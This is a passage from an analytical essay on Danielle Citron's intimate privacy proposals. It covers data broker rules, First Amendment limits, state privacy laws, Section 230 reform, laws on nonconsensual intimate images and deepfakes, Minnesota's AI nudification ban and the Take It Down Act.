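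Feng called it naive to hope that brokers would become guardians. Lina Khan and David Pozen had made this point more sharply in 2019, when they criticized a related proposal to treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries". They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose profits may depend on exploiting users.

Citron's best defence is that her stricter rules do not depend on goodwill. A company that is banned from selling the data, and could lose the right to handle it, has less to gain from disloyalty. But "guardian" poorly describes what brokers would become, since most of her rules would stop them from trading intimate data. Feng's objection is stronger against the duty of loyalty, which regulators would have to enforce inside companies that still profit from their users' attention.

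### Are data rules restrictions on speech?

Courts could strike down some of these laws under the First Amendment. In 2000 the law professor Eugene Volokh described information privacy as a "right to have the government stop you from speaking about me", as Barland recounts. On this view, a company that truthfully tells another company what a customer bought is speaking, and the government needs a very strong reason to silence it. Jane Bambauer extended the argument to data collection in *Is Data Speech?* (2014), arguing that people gather data to learn things, so limits on gathering it are limits on knowledge. In 2021 the facial recognition company Clearview AI invoked the First Amendment to defend its collection of billions of faceprints.

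The most important case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Data companies bought Vermont pharmacies' records of what each doctor prescribed and supplied them to drug manufacturers, who used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them that way, unless the doctor consented. Academics could still have the records, even to promote cheaper generic drugs. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened particular speakers and a particular message. The consent clause did not change the result, because a doctor who refused consent would keep the records only from the speakers Vermont disfavoured.

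Bambauer emphasises Justice Anthony Kennedy's remark that there was "a strong argument" that the prescribing records were speech. If they were, almost any privacy law would be open to challenge. Richards reads the decision more narrowly. He says Vermont lost because it singled out certain speakers and lacked a coherent privacy policy, and that the Court never held that all data is speech. Citron agrees, and points to Kennedy's remark that Vermont could have protected privacy by allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, as the federal health privacy law does.

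Richards's reading fits the decision better, although the remark about health privacy was not part of the holding. For Citron, it has the surprising consequence that a ban on selling intimate data to anyone looks safer in court than a milder law that keeps it only from marketers, because the ban doesn't favour one buyer's message over another's. Each exception that lobbyists won for their industry would make the law harder to defend.

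The sale ban still raises a free-speech problem that Citron's limits on use do not, because selling data means disclosing it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court treated a ban on disclosing an illegally intercepted conversation as a rule about speech, but a ban on using it as a rule about conduct. Citron answers that speech on purely private matters gets less protection, and that the Court has given a person's credit report as an example. A list of people with HIV would surely be private in this sense. Jeffrey Burrill's Grindr records are a harder case, because The Pillar could argue that the conduct of a senior Catholic official was a matter of public interest.

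Citron also rejects the assumption that more privacy means less speech. *Intimate Privacy's Protection Enables Free Speech* (Citron, 2022) extends her argument about trust between partners to speech in general. With Jon Penney and Alexis Shore Ingber, she later looked for signs that surveillance silenced people after *Dobbs*. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their finding that views of Wikipedia articles fell after the decision and the public discussion of data privacy that followed. Fear of surveillance could explain the fall, but so could fading interest in the news. Good evidence that surveillance silences people would give courts a reason to value privacy laws, but they would still have to decide whether a particular law restricts too much speech.

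### How far the law has come

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was the closest Congress came to Citron's scheme. A House committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it. According to The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's data minimization and duty of loyalty*, companies could have collected sensitive data only where "strictly necessary and proportionate", and with a few exceptions they would have needed consent to share it. The bill could therefore have allowed a company to sell such data with a person's consent, even where Citron would forbid the sale.

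Citron told Angwin that the bill covered sexual orientation, but The Nexus of Privacy lists it among the bill's omissions. They may have been describing different drafts. Citron wanted any federal law to set minimum protections that states could strengthen. Whittaker (2025) was still pressing for action on data privacy that December in *Privacy Please! Data Privacy Should Be Tech Priority #1*.

States have passed their own privacy laws, which differ widely. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, on whose board Citron has served, criticised Virginia's law in its Senate testimony, *Protecting the Virtual You*. Virginia requires consent for sensitive data but defines the term narrowly, and companies can collect any other data they disclose in a privacy policy. People who want their data deleted must ask each company separately.

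Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is much stricter. Companies need consent to collect more health data than their service requires. To sell any of it, they need a separate signed authorisation, which expires after a year. The law covers reproductive care and health facts that companies infer from other data, and people can sue companies that violate it. *Dobbs* made such rules more urgent. In *Digital Intrusion on Physical Privacy*, Hinton (2026) argues that criminalising abortion makes the police want reproductive data, which has weaker protection than the contents of a home. But Washington's law covers only health data, so it does little to stop companies from selling people's dating messages or viewing habits.

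Maryland has come closest to the position Citron took in 2022. Its Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data even with consent, and lets companies collect such data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person has requested. Sensitive data includes information about health, sex life, sexual orientation and precise location. Unlike Washington's law, the act gives people no new right to sue. Citron considers private lawsuits essential because public enforcers have too few resources.

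Laws this varied are also hard to follow. Consumer Reports' *Companies Continue to Share Health Data* (2024) examined ten health websites and found at least one privacy concern with nine of them. It was often unclear which state's law applied to which company or data.

Elsewhere, enforcers mostly rely on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2019 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reached a settlement with the dating app Jack'd, which for a year had ignored reports that it stored users' private photographs insecurely. She spoke of the danger to gay, bisexual and transgender people of colour, but she acted under consumer protection law. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reports that a New Mexico deception case ended in one of the largest verdicts a state has won against the company.

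The FTC has sometimes done more than punish deception. Its 2021 settlement with Flo required the period app to tell users about its past data sharing and to get their permission before sharing health information again. In 2023 it moved to bar Premom, an ovulation app, from sharing health data for advertising at all, which is close to what Citron wants from every company. In *Intimate Privacy in a Post-Roe World*, Citron (2023) encouraged the agency to bring more such cases, but each order binds only the company that signs it.

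Flo's users also sued the company, with Meta and Google among the other defendants. Every defendant except Meta settled, for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the users' law firms. In August 2025 a jury found that Meta had violated California's Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against eavesdropping, by recording what women told the app. MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* reports that Meta had argued there was no proof it obtained the data intentionally. The judge upheld the verdict the following month. The users asked for $5,000 each, which could add up to billions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025).

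In late October 2026 the judge said he would approve the settlements, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5 percent. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* quotes him as saying the lawyers were "taking money out of consumers' pockets". The verdict against Meta shows that a company can be liable to people who never dealt with it. But the verdict does not set a precedent, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* points out, and it concerns recording without consent, so in most states an app that asks users first can still send the same data to Meta.

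## Giving victims remedies against abusers and websites

Stricter rules for data companies would have done little for "Joan", the lawyer whose story Citron tells most often. After Joan got home from a work trip, a stranger emailed her a link to a video of her in her hotel bathroom and threatened to share it unless she sent him more nude images. When she refused, he sent it to colleagues and friends, whose names he had apparently taken from her LinkedIn page, and posted it on Pornhub and many other sites. Her full name was embedded in the video, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Professor Citron Discusses New Book* (2022). Joan closed her social media accounts and put off her wedding.

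### Why Joan could not get the video removed

Citron told Hendrix that Pornhub took the video down three times at Joan's request. Each time the man put it back, and eventually the site stopped answering her. Most of the other sites never replied. One, apparently hosted in Russia, offered to remove the video in exchange for more nudes. Copyright law gives websites a strong reason to act on complaints, but Joan did not own the copyright because she had not shot the video.

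The sites could ignore her because of Section 230. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's message because it had acted as a publisher by filtering out profanity. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, feared that companies would respond by not moderating at all. They drafted Section 230, which protects a site that removes offensive material in good faith. A separate clause forbids courts to treat a site as the publisher of what its users post. In *How to Fix Section 230*, Citron (2023) defends the first protection but wants to change the second, because courts have extended it even to sites that ask for illegal images.

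One of her examples is a lawsuit against Grindr by a man named Herrick. By his account, someone used the app to impersonate him and post his nude images, and Grindr did nothing to stop it despite more than 100 emails. The court dismissed the case before Grindr had to answer his claims.

Offline businesses have no such protection. In 2016 a Nashville jury awarded the sportscaster Erin Andrews $55 million after a stalker filmed her in her hotel room. The jury held both the stalker and the companies that owned and ran the hotel liable. Joan might have had a similar claim against her hotel, but winning it would not have taken the video off the internet.

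To sue the man himself, she needed to know who he was. Citron can only presume that a hotel employee hid the camera. *Reconsidering Online Platforms' Liability* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), summarising Citron's argument, notes that even abusers whom victims can name often have too little money to pay damages. Few lawyers will therefore take these cases. The police are often little help, partly because they lack training in online crime and partly because many of these offences are only misdemeanours. The federal law against secret filming applies only on federal land, so it does not cover most hotels.

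### Punishing and suing the abuser

According to Washington Monthly, Citron argues in the book that criminal law should treat all these abuses as a single problem and make exploiting intimate images a felony. The book's definition, which she repeats in *How to Fix Section 230*, covers taking, faking, sending or disclosing intimate images without consent, as well as using them for extortion. A prosecutor could charge everything the man did to Joan under one such law. The definition also seems to cover deepfakes and cyberflashing, which Huq said Citron's concept of intimate privacy leaves out. But because it lists specific acts, lawmakers might still have to amend it when abusers find another method.

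Sentences currently vary widely. A New York financial adviser who secretly recorded sex with three women, then uploaded the videos to share with friends, got ten days of community service. Angwin reports that a man in Washington, DC, got five years in prison in 2022 on charges that included publishing sexual images of his former girlfriend. He had spent years sending them to group chats and her employer.

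Citron defends criminal law mainly as a deterrent, because damages cannot give a victim her old life back. In 2017 the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative asked people who had shared intimate images without consent what would have stopped them. Mary Anne Franks said in a conversation with Citron for UVA Law that the strongest answer was the prospect of jail, and that the risk of a lawsuit worried them less. This is useful evidence, but people are not very good at predicting what would have changed their behaviour, and a long sentence only deters people who expect to get caught. Felony penalties may help more by persuading the police to investigate.

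The penalties would also fall on some people who never meant to hurt anyone. In 2015 Elizabeth Nolan Brown asked in Reason whether the FBI needed to pursue teenagers who share nude pictures of their girlfriends. Citron told Franks that she did not want to throw anyone in jail, and her book proposes a gentler approach to careless users, in which social media companies would make people earn a kind of "learner's permit", then remind them regularly about intimate privacy and send them on refresher courses. This might influence a teenager who wants to impress his friends, but it would be unlikely to stop a blackmailer.

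Citron proposes letting victims sue under a pseudonym, since a lawsuit in a victim's own name can lead more people to look for the pictures. Courts could order websites to remove or block an image, and search engines to de-index it, or leave it out of their results. De-indexing helps victims because employers often search for an applicant's name. Google and Bing already do it voluntarily for nonconsensual images. They announced the policy in 2015, a few months after Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, convened a task force on the problem.

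### How far websites should answer for their users

Citron has changed her position on Section 230 several times. In *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014), she wanted to remove its protection only from the worst sites, those that mainly host nonconsensual pornography or cyberstalking, or that encourage it and charge for its removal. Citron and Wittes (2017) went much further in *The Internet Will Not Break*, proposing to protect a site only if it took reasonable steps against unlawful uses of its service. *The Fight for Privacy* keeps this condition but limits it to unlawful uses that seriously harm others.

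After *Dobbs*, Citron thought even the book's version was too broad. If a state makes it a crime to help someone get an abortion, information about abortion can become illegal too, and a website with a general duty to act against illegal content would have a reason to delete it. She cites a South Carolina bill that would have made it a crime to tell a pregnant woman how to end her pregnancy.

Citron had also learned from FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. Websites could not tell exactly what the law required, and Craigslist closed its personal ads. She and Wittes had left "reasonable steps" undefined, so their proposal could have had the same effect.

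Her revised plan has two parts. First, sites that deliberately solicit, encourage or maintain intimate privacy violations, stalking or harassment would lose their protection. Her example is the Candid Forum, whose front page invited users to submit photographs taken up women's skirts. Victims could sue such a site, though they would still have to prove their claims. She doubts that many sites would escape by moving abroad, because sites load slowly from distant servers and foreign governments can be more intrusive than the American government. But the site in Russia that tried to get more nudes from Joan suggests that some can operate from abroad despite these drawbacks.

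The second part applies to every platform, but only in cases about intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking or cyber harassment. To keep its protection in such a case, a platform would have to show that it had taken steps specified by Congress:

- give people a way to report abuse;
- have a process for handling the reports;
- try to prevent the abuse from recurring;
- keep logs that help victims identify their abusers;
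- remove intimate images, real or fake, that someone posted without the subject's consent;
- remove or block content that a court has found unlawful.

The FTC or another expert agency could then update these duties as technology changed.

At present, a judge can dismiss a case like Herrick's at the outset because Section 230 protects the platform even if everything he says is true. Under Citron's plan, Grindr would have had to produce evidence of how it handled his complaints, and a jury would have decided whether it had done enough. Citron accepts that platforms would settle some weak claims to avoid the expense of fighting them, and would delete some lawful posts because someone complained. She considers this risk worth taking because abuse silences its victims. *Empowering Speech by Moderating It* (Citron and Penney, 2024) develops this argument at length.

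Her bet looks reasonable for nude images, which moderators can usually recognise and which seldom add much to public debate. It is riskier for harassment, because a moderator would have to decide when a series of hostile posts about, say, a local politician had become unlawful. The logging duty is also hard to reconcile with Citron's rule that companies should collect little intimate data and delete it early. Logs that could identify Joan's blackmailer could also identify a woman who asked strangers online about abortion pills.

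As a fallback if Congress will not accept this plan, *Privacy Injunctions* (Citron, 2022) proposes letting victims sue platforms and search engines for an injunction and attorneys' fees. A court could order a platform to remove any intimate image, real or fake, that it hosted without the subject's written consent, unless the public had a legitimate interest in seeing it. One of Citron's models is a New York privacy law that Muhammad Ali used in 1978 to stop *Playgirl* from selling an issue with a nude portrait of him.

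Websites can usually pay the fees, unlike most individual abusers, so lawyers would have a reason to take these cases. But each order binds only one site. A victim could show it to other sites and ask them to cooperate, but she would have to sue each one that refused, which Joan could have spent years doing.

### Free speech and intimate images

An order to take down a photograph restricts speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually survive "strict scrutiny", which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Some early laws on intimate images were too broad, and in 2015 Arizona agreed in a settlement to stop enforcing its law.

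Between 2019 and 2022, the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana all upheld more careful statutes, which Franks helped to draft. The Vermont court saw little constitutional difference between banning the disclosure of nude images and banning the disclosure of other private information, such as health records.

The defendant in the Illinois case, *People v. Austin* (2019), was Bethany Austin, who had found nude pictures that a neighbour sent to her fiancé. After he blamed Austin for their break-up, she sent his family a letter that included the pictures. The court upheld the Illinois statute, which does not require an intent to harm, though many people would sympathise with Austin's wish to tell her side. Citron told Hendrix that the laws her group worked on had survived strict scrutiny. The Illinois court applied a less demanding test, partly because it considered the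 images a purely private matter, so the decision supports her less than she suggests.

Cases about images of politicians are harder. Katie Hill, a former congresswoman, sued the owner of the website RedState for publishing partly redacted nude photographs of her. One showed her with a former campaign worker she had had an affair with, and another showed her holding a bong. A California court dismissed the case because the pictures bore on her fitness for office, and ordered her to pay about $54,000 of the publisher's legal fees. Citron thinks RedState could have described the photographs instead of printing them. Readers would have learned just as much, but a judge who enforced her view would be deciding how a news site may prove its story.

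The newest dispute is over Minnesota's 2026 ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to make nude or sexual images of real people. The bill passed 132 to 1 in the House and 65 to 0 in the Senate, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Officials can fine companies whose tools make such images. xAI, the Elon Musk company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in July, days before the law took effect. TechSpot reports the company's estimate that a business whose users made 100,000 of these images would owe $50 billion.

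xAI is not a sympathetic plaintiff, because people had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, but Mike Masnick thinks it has a strong case. In his Techdirt posts, which appear in Masnick and Moody's *Nudification stories*, he points out that the law makes no exception for consent and counts the inner thigh as an intimate part. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator he quotes, reads the law as forbidding Grok to turn a picture of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini, even at her own request. xAI adds that the law has no exemption for medical images or political parody. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), by contrast, the Minnesota Supreme Court relied on the consent requirement and exemptions in the state's earlier law on sharing intimate images when it upheld that law.

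Lawmakers had a practical reason to leave consent out. Software cannot determine whether the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed, and an abuser can always say that she did. Still, Citron's own definition requires a lack of consent, and it is hard to see why a state should stop adults from altering pictures of themselves. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office defended the law on other grounds, arguing in a court filing that because xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it, the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones.

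Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law on July 31 and again on September 4, 2026. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. He also weighed against xAI that it had delayed, since the governor had signed the bill on May 7. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

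Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court had ruled against a state legislator for a similar reason in February, but she had waited 16 months to seek an order against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. Masnick replies that less than three months is an ordinary time to prepare a constitutional challenge, which seems fair. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that the law had in any case changed Grok in the state before the September ruling.

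### What lawmakers have enacted

In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, the first general federal ban on publishing nonconsensual intimate images. A person who knowingly publishes such an image of an adult, or threatens to, can go to prison for up to two years. Bailie (2026) explains in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, that the offences cover AI-made fakes as well as real images. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this rule.

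The Take It Down Act's removal rule resembles the one Citron proposed in 2023, which she modelled on copyright law. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and makes anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for damages, but the Act has neither safeguard. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms with only 48 hours to decide would delete lawful material to be safe. Citron's own Cyber Civil Rights Initiative welcomed the new crimes but warned that people could misuse the removal rule. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that he was going to use the law himself.

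The Take It Down Act does not let victims sue. Since October 2022, a separate federal law has let people sue whoever discloses real intimate images of them, and they can do so under a pseudonym. The DEFIANCE Act would allow similar suits over sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, but the House had still not voted when Paris Hilton appealed to its leaders on November 18 in *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough* (Hilton, 2026). She wrote that she had found more than 105,000 sexual deepfakes of herself with the help of Loti, a company she works for. More than 74,000 had come down, but about 30,000 were still online, even though she is a celebrity with professional help.

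South Korea's law goes much further. Making a sexual deepfake there carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three. Citron has advised the South Korean government, and in 2022 she told UVA Law that the change she had seen there in four years gave her hope. American lawmakers would probably struggle to copy the ban on watching, because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home.

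In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create an intimate image of someone, or ask another person to create one, without the subject's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Prosecutors need not prove the offender's motive. This fits Citron's view that a man who wants to show off can do as much damage as one who wants revenge. But only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try the offence, so it is much less serious than the felony she asks for.

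### Joan's case under the law of 2026

If the same thing happened to Joan today, federal prosecutors could charge the man with threatening to publish the video and with publishing it. State law would still cover the hidden camera. Joan could sue him in federal court under a pseudonym, and she would not need the DEFIANCE Act because the video is real. None of this would help until someone identified him, and federal law still does not require websites to keep the logs Citron wants.

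Pornhub would have 48 hours to remove the video after Joan made a valid request, and the FTC could act if the site stopped answering her. The man would also find it harder to repost the video, because a site can store a digital fingerprint of an image, called a hash, and use it to block identical copies. StopNCII, a British-run database, shares these hashes among companies including Meta, TikTok and Bumble. If he altered the video enough to change its hash, Joan would have to report it again.

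Many of the smaller sites would probably keep ignoring her. She could report them to the FTC, but the agency has little power over a site in Russia, and Section 230 would still stop her from suing them. Google could leave them out of searches for her name. The removal rule does not apply to email, so her colleagues would still have the copies he emailed them.
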